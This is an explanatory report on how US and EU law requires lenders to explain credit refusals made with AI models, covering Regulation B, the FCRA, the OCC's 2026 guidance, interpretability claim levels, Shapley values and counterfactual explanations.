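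For complex models, the withdrawal therefore changed little. The ECOA has no exception for systems their owners do not understand, and the commentary still requires accuracy. When Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked for advice on AI in 2026, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), a consumer group, answered that federal law already requires lenders to explain refusals made with AI. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged regulators to enforce the existing requirements and reject complexity as an excuse.

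The withdrawal of Circular 2023-03 matters more, because a lender can now argue that "purchasing history" is as specific as "length of residence", which the commentary accepts. A supervisor can reply that "purchasing history" covers thousands of different facts and "length of residence" only one, but has to base that argument on the word "specific" because it can no longer cite the CFPB's example.

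### Credit scores and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

A consumer who is refused credit may receive a second list that looks much like the first. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and those who use their reports, requires a separate notice when a lender relies even partly on a credit report. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the FCRA also requires a notice for some decisions based on information from other third parties or from the lender's corporate affiliates.

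If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. These factors explain the score, but the score may not have decided the application. For example, high card balances might have lowered a consumer's bureau score, while the lender refused the loan because the consumer's salary had stopped. According to the CFPB commentary, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA.

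| | ECOA reasons | FCRA key factors |
|---|---|---|
| What they explain | The lender's decision | The credit score the lender used |
| When a lender owes them | After adverse action, in the notice or on request | After adverse action in which it used a credit score |
| Number | No fixed number; more than four are unlikely to help | Up to four, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them |

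A lender cannot meet the ECOA duty by pointing to the credit report. If overdue debts in the report led to the refusal, the notice must name the overdue debts. This rule is useful when a neural network takes bureau data as input, because the lender might otherwise present the key factors supplied by the bureau as its own reasons.

### Discrimination law since July 2026

Regulation B also implements the ECOA's ban on discrimination, and the CFPB has narrowed that part of the regulation. For almost 50 years the regulation recorded that Congress intended an "effects test" for what lawyers call *disparate impact*. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful, unless it meets a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of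 a protected characteristic.

A CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now states that the ECOA does not provide for it. A neutral criterion can still break the law if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* stresses that this intentional use of proxies remains fully prohibited.

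The rule did not change section 1002.9. In its summary, the CFPB (2026) lists three subjects of the amendments: disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which sharply criticises the rule, includes adverse action notices among the provisions that the rule did not change.

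Training can produce a feature inside a neural network that tracks ethnic origin, even if nobody at the lender wanted one. Under the effects test, an agency could start from unequal approval rates and ask the lender to justify them. Under the new wording, the agency needs evidence of what people intended, which the network's activations cannot provide. Emails showing that the lender had found the feature and kept it for its effect on one group would be much better evidence.

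Better Markets argues that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect discrimination by AI models, because they discriminate largely through neutral-looking data. An agency can still run that analysis, but if the CFPB's interpretation stands, the agency can no longer bring an ECOA claim based on the result.

The rule may not survive, because the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to annul it. NCLC reports that the Alliance's complaint challenges both the rule's content and the procedure used to adopt it. Courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so a judge could read the ECOA differently even if the rule survives. For mortgages and other housing loans, the Fair Housing Act separately allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court held in 2015. Some state laws allow them for other kinds of credit.

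### Guidance for banks and their examiners

Bank supervisors are interested in explanations for a different reason, which is that a bank that misunderstands its own model may lose money. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance appears in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, and in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

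It covers how banks develop, test, validate and monitor models, including models they buy. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. With the same bulletin, the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank could therefore confirm that a model predicts defaults well without checking whether the reasons it sends to applicants are true. The guidance is also unenforceable, and the OCC states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, notes that supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner who finds inaccurate reasons in a bank's notices should cite Regulation B.

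The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or take actions on their own. It probably covers a transformer that only outputs a probability of default. The boundary can be awkward in a system like Slope's, where a language model labels each transaction before the credit model processes it. A bank with a similar design might treat only the credit model as covered. Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion because it leaves banks to govern the systems they understand least.

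The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order from the autumn of 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, along with their expected future capabilities, not machines that outperform humans. The OCC lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review, but says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

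Examiners are to judge a system by the consequences of its failure, the decisions a bank lets it make and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. This approach suits credit because a small network that refuses loans can do more harm than a large language model that drafts internal memos.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework lists explainability among nine factors that could be relevant when a bank classifies the risk of a use, along with reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. The law firm says that a bank's legal obligations stay the same, but that a system's complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation. The OCC had already named "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of advanced AI in a spring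 report quoted by Goodwin (2026).

Better Markets criticized the framework later in November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the framework does not address the risk that models reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's AI work, asked how a bank can call its processes credible if it cannot explain a refusal. His colleague Phillip Basil said the OCC left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

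The OCC describes the document as a resource for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it and did not intend to create new expectations. The agency thus concedes the complaint that requirements are missing.

The criticism is only partly fair. The OCC acknowledged that opacity can make outcomes hard to explain, and Morrison Foerster describes a governance component under which boards and senior managers may set a risk appetite for AI and name accountable executives. But in the same component, the OCC also writes that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, which supports the charge of inconsistency. The framework may influence banks more than its legal status suggests. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues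 first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance.

Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. The ECOA already requires lenders to give reasons, but it is unclear who will check them. Cooley reports that the OCC has deferred fair lending examinations and removed references to disparate impact from its guidance. Refused applicants can sue under the ECOA, but an applicant who receives a false but plausible reason has little cause to suspect it.

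### State enforcement and California's rules

States have filled part of the gap. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. She also alleged that the company had not tested its models for such effects and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for rejecting them. Earnest agreed to test its models, assess their risks and report to her office.

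The main allegation concerned a named input, a college's default rate, so investigators could make it without decoding a neural network. If a network had learned a similar pattern from raw transactions, the pattern would have been harder to find in a list of inputs, though it could still have appeared in approval rates. The CFPB's 2026 rule has weakened the federal basis for such a case, but NCLC expects the agency's reading of the ECOA to have little or no influence on how state courts interpret their own discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law.

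California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for automated decisions, and these rules are closer to the European model. They cover significant decisions, including those on lending, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Businesses must notify people before using such technology, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request the system's logic and how it produced their outcome. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

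However, most consumer lending falls outside these rules. California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law or the FCRA already covers, which includes most of what a lender gets from consumers and credit bureaus. Federal financial privacy law protects people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes, so a sole proprietor in California applying for a business loan may have a better claim to an explanation of the system's logic than someone applying for a credit card.

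## Turning a legal demand into a claim that can be tested

An audit report could contain both "A shorter credit history lowered this score" and "the model represents nationality", but the two claims need different tests. The model is a function S that turns an applicant's data x into a score S(x). To test the claim about credit history, an examiner changes the recorded history from one year to, say, five, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. If the score rises from 590 to 612, the short history lowered the score by 22 points compared with a five-year one.

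That sentence is an *input claim*, because it concerns how the output depends on the data. An *internal claim*, such as the one about nationality, concerns the activations between the data and the output. If two models give every possible applicant the same score but compute it differently, an input claim is true of both or of neither, while an internal claim may be true of only one. Rerunning a model on changed data and looking only at the scores therefore cannot show whether an internal claim is true.

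*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs are association, the effect of a deliberate change, and what a different change would have done in one particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. An applicant who asks what would have got her the loan is asking a question on the top rung. If she is asking about inputs, the lender can answer by rerunning the stored model on her data with those inputs changed. The question is much harder to answer for internal features, because someone first has to know which change to the activations amounts to "income is regular".

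### Six claims about the inside of a model

Shi and colleagues grade internal claims on six levels. The credit examples in the table all use the feature "income is irregular".

| Level | Claim | Credit example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Represented | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a stated method that ignores them | The activations improve on guessing from the share of applicants with irregular incomes | A test on new applicants, compared with that baseline |
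| 2. Accessible | A decoder of a stated class recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe recovers irregularity with an R² of at least 0.9 | The accuracy, the decoder class and the population tested |
| 3. Identified | A method finds the feature's own direction from samples of activations | The direction found is the one along which the network stores irregular income | Known features to compare with, or a proof whose assumptions hold for this network |
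| 4. Functionally substitutable | A reconstruction can replace the activations without changing the model's behaviour | Applicants get the same scores when the model runs on the reconstruction | A comparison of both versions, including applicants near the cut-off |
| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature inside the network changes the output through the claimed pathway | Removing the feature raises the score through the layer said to use it | Interventions, compared with similar interventions on other directions |
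| 6. Mechanistically faithful | The account predicts internal and output changes that nobody used to build it | The account correctly forecasts how new applicants' scores respond to new interventions | Forecasts recorded before the tests |

Level 1 is easy to meet. A decoder with an R² of 0.05 meets it if the baseline is the average, even though it leaves 95% of the variation unexplained. Level 2 sets a threshold, but the result depends on the decoder, as the example of two features sharing one neuron showed. An auditor's claim that a feature is accessible therefore can't be tested unless the auditor names the decoder class.

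A decoder can also read a feature accurately without revealing how the network stores it. Let f₁ be "income is irregular" and f₂ "rent is overdue", with directions w₁ and w₂. The activations are then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = ½(f₁ + f₂)(w₁ + w₂) + ½(f₁ − f₂)(w₁ − w₂)

On the right-hand side, the network appears instead to store overall financial strain and the difference between income trouble and rent trouble. Both descriptions fit the activations perfectly, and an analyst can read irregular income under either. Level 2 therefore does not imply level 3, because choosing between the descriptions requires a further assumption, such as that few features are active at once.

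Even a correctly identified direction accounts for only part of the activations. If a dictionary has a feature for irregular income but none for recent arrears, a model running on the reconstruction may score people with arrears too high, so level 4 fails. A perfect substitution also cannot show which description is right, because both sides of the equation rebuild h exactly.

A good reconstruction may include features that later layers ignore, so level 4 does not establish level 5 for any individual feature. Detecting a feature also does not establish how much it matters. Gurnee and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found single neurons in language models that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

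Level 5 evidence covers only the interventions and cases that researchers have tested. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with language models that refuse harmful requests. Researchers who induce refusals by changing certain activations can say that the change works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that it will withstand new attempts to bypass it. In a credit model, removing "income is irregular" might raise employees' scores by 15 points but leave self-employed applicants' scores unchanged because the network handles them by another route. An explanation based on tests with employees would then have sound causal evidence but still be wrong about the mechanism.

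An investigation can reach one level without establishing the levels below it. When researchers swapped the part of a language model's activations that carries the day or month, the model's answers to calendar questions changed. Shi and colleagues count this as evidence of causal use, although it is still disputed which features make up that part. An audit report should therefore name the level of each claim and the evidence for that level.

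### Legal phrases as technical claims

The statutes and rulings were not written with these levels in mind, so the table gives the closest technical claim for each legal phrase. The first phrase has two rows because lawyers can read it in two ways.

| Legal phrase or question | Technical claim | Kind of claim | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Procedure and principles actually applied" (GDPR), input reading | The system used these data in these stages, and a stated change in the data would have changed the result | Input claim, plus facts about the lender's process | Records of the process; reruns on changed data |
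| The same phrase, internal reading | The network computed the result in the way described | Internal claim, level 6 | Forecasts of new interventions |
| "Principal reasons" (US credit law) | These factors lowered the score more than any factor left out | Input claim, if the inputs mean something to a person | Input attribution, checked by reruns |
| "Role of the AI system" (AI Act, Article 86) | The output settled the case, or an employee weighed it with other material | Fact about the lender's process | Decision logs; how often staff depart from the output |
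| Does the model use a protected characteristic? As an input | The characteristic is among the data, and changing it changes the score | Input claim | List of inputs; reruns |
| The same question, about an inferred characteristic | The network infers the characteristic, and the score depends on the inference | Internal claim, level 5 | Interventions on activations |

The word "principal" adds a ranking requirement. A lender that lists a short credit history as a principal reason must show both that the short history lowered the score and that no bigger factor is missing from the list.

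The phrase "role of the AI system" concerns the organisation more than the network. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives consumers an explanation. The technical claim would be much the same under the directive.

A supervisor who asks whether a model "uses" ethnic origin needs to decide which of the last two rows that means before anyone runs a test. Górski points out that neutral-looking data can act as a proxy for race or gender. A lender can then truthfully say that the characteristic is not an input, even though the network infers it. Comparing approval rates between groups is a different test, which requires data on outcomes and group membership but no access to the network.

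### Why most explanations do not depend on decoding the network

Most duties lenders owe to individuals fall in the rows about inputs and processes. An applicant can dispute a fact about herself, correct a record or change her behaviour, but she can do very little with a direction in activation space. Legal commentary on the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment also mostly favours explaining decisions through their inputs. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* notes that methods exist for generating "what-if" explanations for any type of scoring model, and the Swiss banking-law commentary CDBF considers it a good method to show how changes in the data affect the result.

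Superposition itself provides a hard test of this argument. Recall the applicant whose stopped salary and payday loan cancelled out in a single neuron, h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose later layers deduct 40 points for either warning sign, the rest of her data would give her 600 points, and the pass mark is 620. Her score is then

S = 600 − 40 × |f₁ − f₂|

With both warning signs, she scores 600 and is refused. The lender tells her the reason was her stopped salary. An examiner restores the salary in her data and reruns the model. Her score falls to 560, because the stopped salary had been adding 40 points, which cancelled the effect of the loan. If the examiner removes both warning signs, the score returns to 600, so the refusal must have come from something else in her data. The examiner has shown that the stated reason is false without knowing that the neuron exists.

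The example also shows that such tests need care. Removing only the loan also lowers the score, so to an examiner who changes one fact at a time, each fact will seem to help the applicant. The examiner must change both at once to find that together they make no difference. Interference inside a network can thus make scores behave oddly, but an examiner can detect this behaviour from outside by trying the right changes.

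One objection to relying on input claims is practical. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) warns that counterfactual explanations of black-box models may take a lot of time and resources and may still be approximate. The burden is real, but rerunning the lender's own model gives an exact answer for the change tested. The explanation becomes approximate when the lender substitutes a simpler model or cannot search all the changes that might have led to approval.

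Górski argues that technical explanations of any kind often leave consumers with nothing they can use, and that the right to an explanation should also include a legal justification of the decision. He has a point when a score rests on something a lender should not consider. "You would have been approved at 50 instead of 55" is a clear input claim, but it leaves open whether the lender may count age in this way. A justification can't replace the input claim, though, because a lender could write a persuasive defence of refusing people with unstable incomes even when this applicant's income had no effect on her score.

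### When the inputs mean nothing to a person

The argument weakens for models that read raw transactions. According to *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), Revolut's model reads up to 6,500 events from a customer's history, including payments, trades and taps in the app. Each event can contain up to 24 *tokens*, the symbols that a transformer processes, so one customer's history can contain up to 156,000 tokens. The model receives amounts as percentile bands and free text as fragments, so "metal plan" becomes "met", "al" and "plan". Braithwaite and colleagues explain that Nubank's nuFormer also splits transaction descriptions into fragments.

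A lender could report that the score would have been 0.02 points higher without the fragment "al" in a payment on 12 March. This input claim could be true and still be useless as a reason. A useful reason has to be a concept such as irregular income, which is not among the inputs.

Some concepts can still be tested from outside by changing many payments together. Compare these two sentences:

> If your monthly deposits had been equal over the past six months, your score would have been 628.

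> Our model detected that your income is irregular.

The first is an input claim, and an examiner can check it by editing the deposits and rerunning the model. The second is an internal claim. If the lender gives it as the reason for a refusal, it needs level 5 evidence, because a feature that the network represents but does not use cannot have caused the refusal.

However, the edited payment history has to be plausible. PRAGMA reads a customer's balance band alongside the events, so an examiner who adds a missing salary but leaves the balance unchanged creates an account that could hardly exist. Editing payments also tests only the concepts that somebody has thought of. The network may have learned to react to a pattern that the lender has no name for and that no list of proposed reasons will include. To find the concepts the network formed by itself, the examiner has to recover features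 from the activations, which superposition again makes difficult.

Superposition is also an obstacle whenever an auditor describes the inside of a model, however clear the inputs are. Denials are especially hard to establish. "The model does not represent nationality" is a denial at level 1, so it covers every possible decoder, including ones the auditor never tried. "The score does not depend on the model's representation of nationality" is a narrower denial, at level 5, and is usually closer to what a supervisor needs to know.

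### Two readings of "actually applied"

Under the GDPR, an applicant can demand the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The two nouns come from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, which the CJEU noted use words meaning "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic" (paragraph 42). The court did not say whether "procedure" means the steps a lender follows in handling an application or the computation inside the model.

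Both readings go further than an older one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) thought the regulators' guidelines seemed to require general information about how a system works, rather than an explanation of an individual decision. The Court ruled out that reading by extending the right to cover the result as well as the mechanism (paragraph 57).

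The *internal reading* requires an explanation to be faithful to the computation that produced the result. The judgment offers some support for this reading. Paragraph 57 covers "the functioning of the mechanism", and paragraph 53 requires the right of access to let people check that the processing of their data is lawful. Paragraph 62 suggests that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, but a lawyer could argue that the words "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" there describe only the explanation's form.

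The best argument for this reading uses two models that produce identical scores. Model A computes risk directly from payments, while model B first infers the applicant's nationality from the same payments and then uses that inference to compute risk. No claim about inputs can distinguish the two models. But an applicant scored by model B might object to the inference, and she would not learn of it from a letter that mentions only inputs and outcomes.

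On the *input reading*, "actually" means that the lender must describe the specific processing that led to the refusal. This fits the case, in which the disclosed score contradicted the refusal. Paragraph 61 links the phrase to the applicant's understanding of which of her data were used in the decision. The Vienna court had asked whether she could demand an "exhaustive" explanation (paragraph 38), but the answer omits that word and requires "relevant information" (paragraph 66). The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step, which suggests that it did not expect applicants to follow the computation.

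The input reading is the better interpretation of what an applicant must receive. Model B is still a problem, but a supervisory authority can investigate it better than an applicant can, because the authority can obtain the model and run interventions on it.

Under the input reading, a lender must keep the exact model version and the applicant's data, so that somebody can rerun the decision, and must describe the stages of its process accurately. It can do both today with any network. Under the internal reading, it would need level 6 evidence for the computation behind each refusal and have to condense it into a short letter. Since complexity is no excuse (paragraph 61), a lender without such evidence could not lawfully use the network for fully automated refusals. It would have to go back to a scorecard or let employees make the decisions. The judgment mentions no such ban, but a cautious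 lender can prepare for one by keeping untested claims about the network's internals out of its letters and by storing enough records of each decision for an authority to examine the network later.

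## Giving one applicant reasons from inputs and outputs

On the input reading, a lender can explain a refusal using only the stored model and the applicant's data. It still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change the reasons even when the model is a simple scorecard.

### One refusal, two permitted reasons

Suppose a scorecard awards points for three factors: utilisation (the share of their credit limits that applicants have borrowed), length of credit history, and inquiries (recent applications for credit elsewhere). Applicants need at least 90 points to pass, and one applicant scores 60.

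| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just above pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 40 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| History length | 15 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Inquiries | 25 | 37 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 102 | 42 | 92 | 32 |

She loses most on utilisation when compared with all applicants, but when compared with people who only just passed, she loses most on history length and least on utilisation. People near the pass mark in this example also use much of their credit, but they make up for it with longer histories. The commentary on Regulation B allows both comparisons, so the lender may send her either reason.

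Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, favour a comparison close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, so it should show where she fell short of qualifying. The numbers here support that choice, since the shortfalls in the last column add up to 32 points, close to the 30 she lacked. The other comparison measures her against many people who passed comfortably.

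A supervisor cannot call either reason false, but can require the lender to use one comparison for everybody. Otherwise the lender could pick whichever reason it prefers to disclose to each applicant. To check "history length", an examiner gives the applicant a history worth 30 points and reruns the scorecard. The applicant's score should rise by 15 points, and by less when the examiner does the same with utilisation or inquiries instead.

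### Shapley values

*Shapley values* substitute for the separate factor scores that a neural network lacks. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. In credit, the participants are the factors, and the lender divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant, the *baseline*.

Let v(S) be the model's output when the factors in the set S have the applicant's values and all other factors have the baseline's. If N is the set of all n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

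φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value of factor i is calculated by switching the factors one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's. It is the change in the score when i switches, averaged over every possible order. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before i.

With two factors, this takes four runs of the model:

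| History | Utilisation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's | Baseline's | 640 |
| Applicant's | Baseline's | 630 |
| Baseline's | Applicant's | 620 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 570 |

Her short history lowers her score by 10 points if it switches first and by 50 if it switches second, so its Shapley value is −30. Her high utilisation lowers it by 20 points if it switches first and by 60 if it switches second, so its Shapley value is −40. The two values add up to −70, the whole gap between 640 and 570. In a scorecard, a factor lowers the score by the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value is its shortfall. The choice between the two averages in Regulation B is therefore a choice of baseline, and a lender using a neural network has to make it too.

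Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for adverse action notices. The lender groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, computes Shapley values against an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest values. The Wells Fargo researchers allow several baselines, including the point on the decision boundary nearest to the applicant, but their example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input, which describes someone who would easily be approved.

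The values add up to the exact total whatever baseline the lender chooses, which can make the method look more objective than it is. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes the values exactly for six groups of inputs, which takes 64 runs for each reference applicant, and then averages them over several applicants who passed. It warns that an exact total does not show that the lender chose appropriate references.

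### Joint effects that hide a reason

Shapley values split a joint effect between the factors that produce it, so a notice based on them can omit an important reason. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds, a scale of default risk on which independent effects add up. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's risk by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments independently raise it by 3, and inquiries by 2.5. Each of the first two factors gets a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries.

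Yet correcting the utilisation alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's utilisation, she would have no reason to check it.

One might instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, but this fails when either factor is enough to trigger the penalty:

| The penalty of 4 applies if | History corrected | Utilisation corrected | Both corrected | Shapley values |
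|---|---|---|---|---|
| both factors are adverse | Penalty gone | Penalty gone | Penalty gone | 2 and 2 |
| at least one factor is adverse | Penalty stays | Penalty stays | Penalty gone | 2 and 2 |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows, although correcting one factor removes the penalty in the first row and has no effect in the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that US law doesn't settle how joint effects should determine the order of reasons. A supervisor checking a notice should therefore correct factors in pairs as well as singly, including factors the notice leaves out. If an unnamed factor matters more than a named one, the lender should have to justify its ranking.

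### Correlated inputs

Many credit inputs, such as salary and bonus, carry nearly the same information. Training can make a model rely mainly on one of them, and a different random starting point may make it rely on the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable when the lender retrains, and complete (free of ties). When retraining changes which input the model relies on more, a faithful ranking without ties must change too.

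Researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income inputs and three unrelated inputs, and trained 25 tree ensembles that differed only in their randomness. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% received different top reasons from different models. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

In real data from Lending Club, a US loan platform, the same researchers found no unstable pairs, even though some inputs were strongly correlated. An applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. Rankings become unstable only if inputs are correlated and similarly important. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports a related pattern in Taiwanese credit card data, where the strongest and weakest inputs kept their ranks across models but those in the middle often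 did not.

An unstable reason can still be true. "Low salary" may correctly describe the model that refused the applicant, even if its successor would have produced "low bonus". Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which made every top reason in their simulation stable. This remedy is questionable for a legal notice, because only one of those models made the decision and Regulation B requires the notice to give the factors actually scored.

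Merging salary and bonus into "income from employment" seems better, because the reason still accurately describes the model used for the decision. But merging can make a reason vague. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a large value for a group of revolving-credit inputs doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

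Correlation also complicates the supervisor's reruns, because inputs that depend on each other, such as salary and debt-to-income ratio, have to change together. Shapley calculations can change one without the other when they combine some of the applicant's values with some of the baseline's.

### How often methods disagree

SHAP is a widely used family of methods for calculating Shapley values, usually with the training data as the baseline. LIME, its best-known rival, slightly alters the applicant's data many times and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. The two often pick similar inputs but rank them differently. On one credit dataset, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that they shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found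 that they shared only six top inputs on a well-known German credit dataset.

These figures show that a lender could change its stated reasons by changing its software. They describe rankings over whole datasets, though, so they don't measure how often two methods would give one applicant different reasons. Some disagreement is unavoidable because SHAP compares the applicant with people who may be very different from her, while LIME describes what happens when her own data change a little.

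Changing the model has a similar effect, even when the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models with equivalent predictions, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of them, the models differed in at least one of their top three SHAP inputs. That disagreement gives a measure of the risk in explaining a decision with a stand-in model, even one whose predictions match, though it doesn't discredit SHAP.

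### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

The reason "high utilisation: −40 points" does not guarantee that lowering utilisation would raise an applicant's score, though she will probably read it that way. Suppose utilisation is the model's only input, and the model gives her 580 at 60% utilisation and the baseline 620 at 20%. The attribution is −40 regardless of the scores the model gives between those two levels, so cutting her utilisation to 50% might lower her score to 570.

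*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

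Suppose somebody wants to use such an attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's current income. Call the probability of correctly recognising a rising score the specificity, and the probability of correctly recognising a falling one the sensitivity, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both measures, so no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

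The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question. It also assumes that the lender's type of model is flexible enough to behave in either way near the applicant while following simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this second condition, but linear scorecards don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for scorecards.

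Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on real datasets, because a lender could object that the theorem concerns the worst case and that training rarely produces such models. In these tests, SHAP predicted whether increasing an input would raise the output about as well as random guessing. They also proved that, in a very simple family of one-input models, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

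A US notice can still use Shapley values to identify the largest parts of the gap to a stated baseline, but the result invalidates advice that the lender or the applicant derives from those values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which an examiner can do. If a letter implies that lower utilisation would help, the examiner can try 55%, 50% and 40% and check whether the score improves.

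### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation starts from such reruns. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who introduced the method for automated decisions, treat it as a search for the smallest change that would have produced a different result. In credit terms, the lender looks for altered data x′ that

minimise d(x, x′) subject to S(x′) ≥ pass mark

where x is the applicant's data, S is the model's score and d measures the distance between the two sets of data. To carry out the search, they minimise

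λ(S(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score. The first term penalises answers that miss the desired score, and they increase its weight λ until the result comes close enough.

The answer depends on how one measures distance. Suppose an applicant has 590 points and needs 620. Each percentage point she cuts from her utilisation adds one point, and each further year of credit history adds ten. She could reach 620 if she cut utilisation by 30 percentage points, had three more years of history, or cut utilisation by 10 percentage points and had two more years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies among people, then adding the results. If utilisation typically varies by 20 percentage points and history by four years, the three distances are 1.5, 0.75 and 1. The nearest answer is then three more years of history, which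 she can get only by waiting.

All three statements are true, and the lender chooses which one she receives. It can exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, but that may leave no change to suggest. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) examines this problem in three sets of US rules, on food assistance, student aid and public housing. Among refusals with several independent reasons, between 45% and 86% could not be reversed by any change within the applicant's power. These are percentages of possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants. The problem also arises for a lender that applies several automatic exclusions. An honest lender would then have to tell the applicant that no change available to her would have led to approval.

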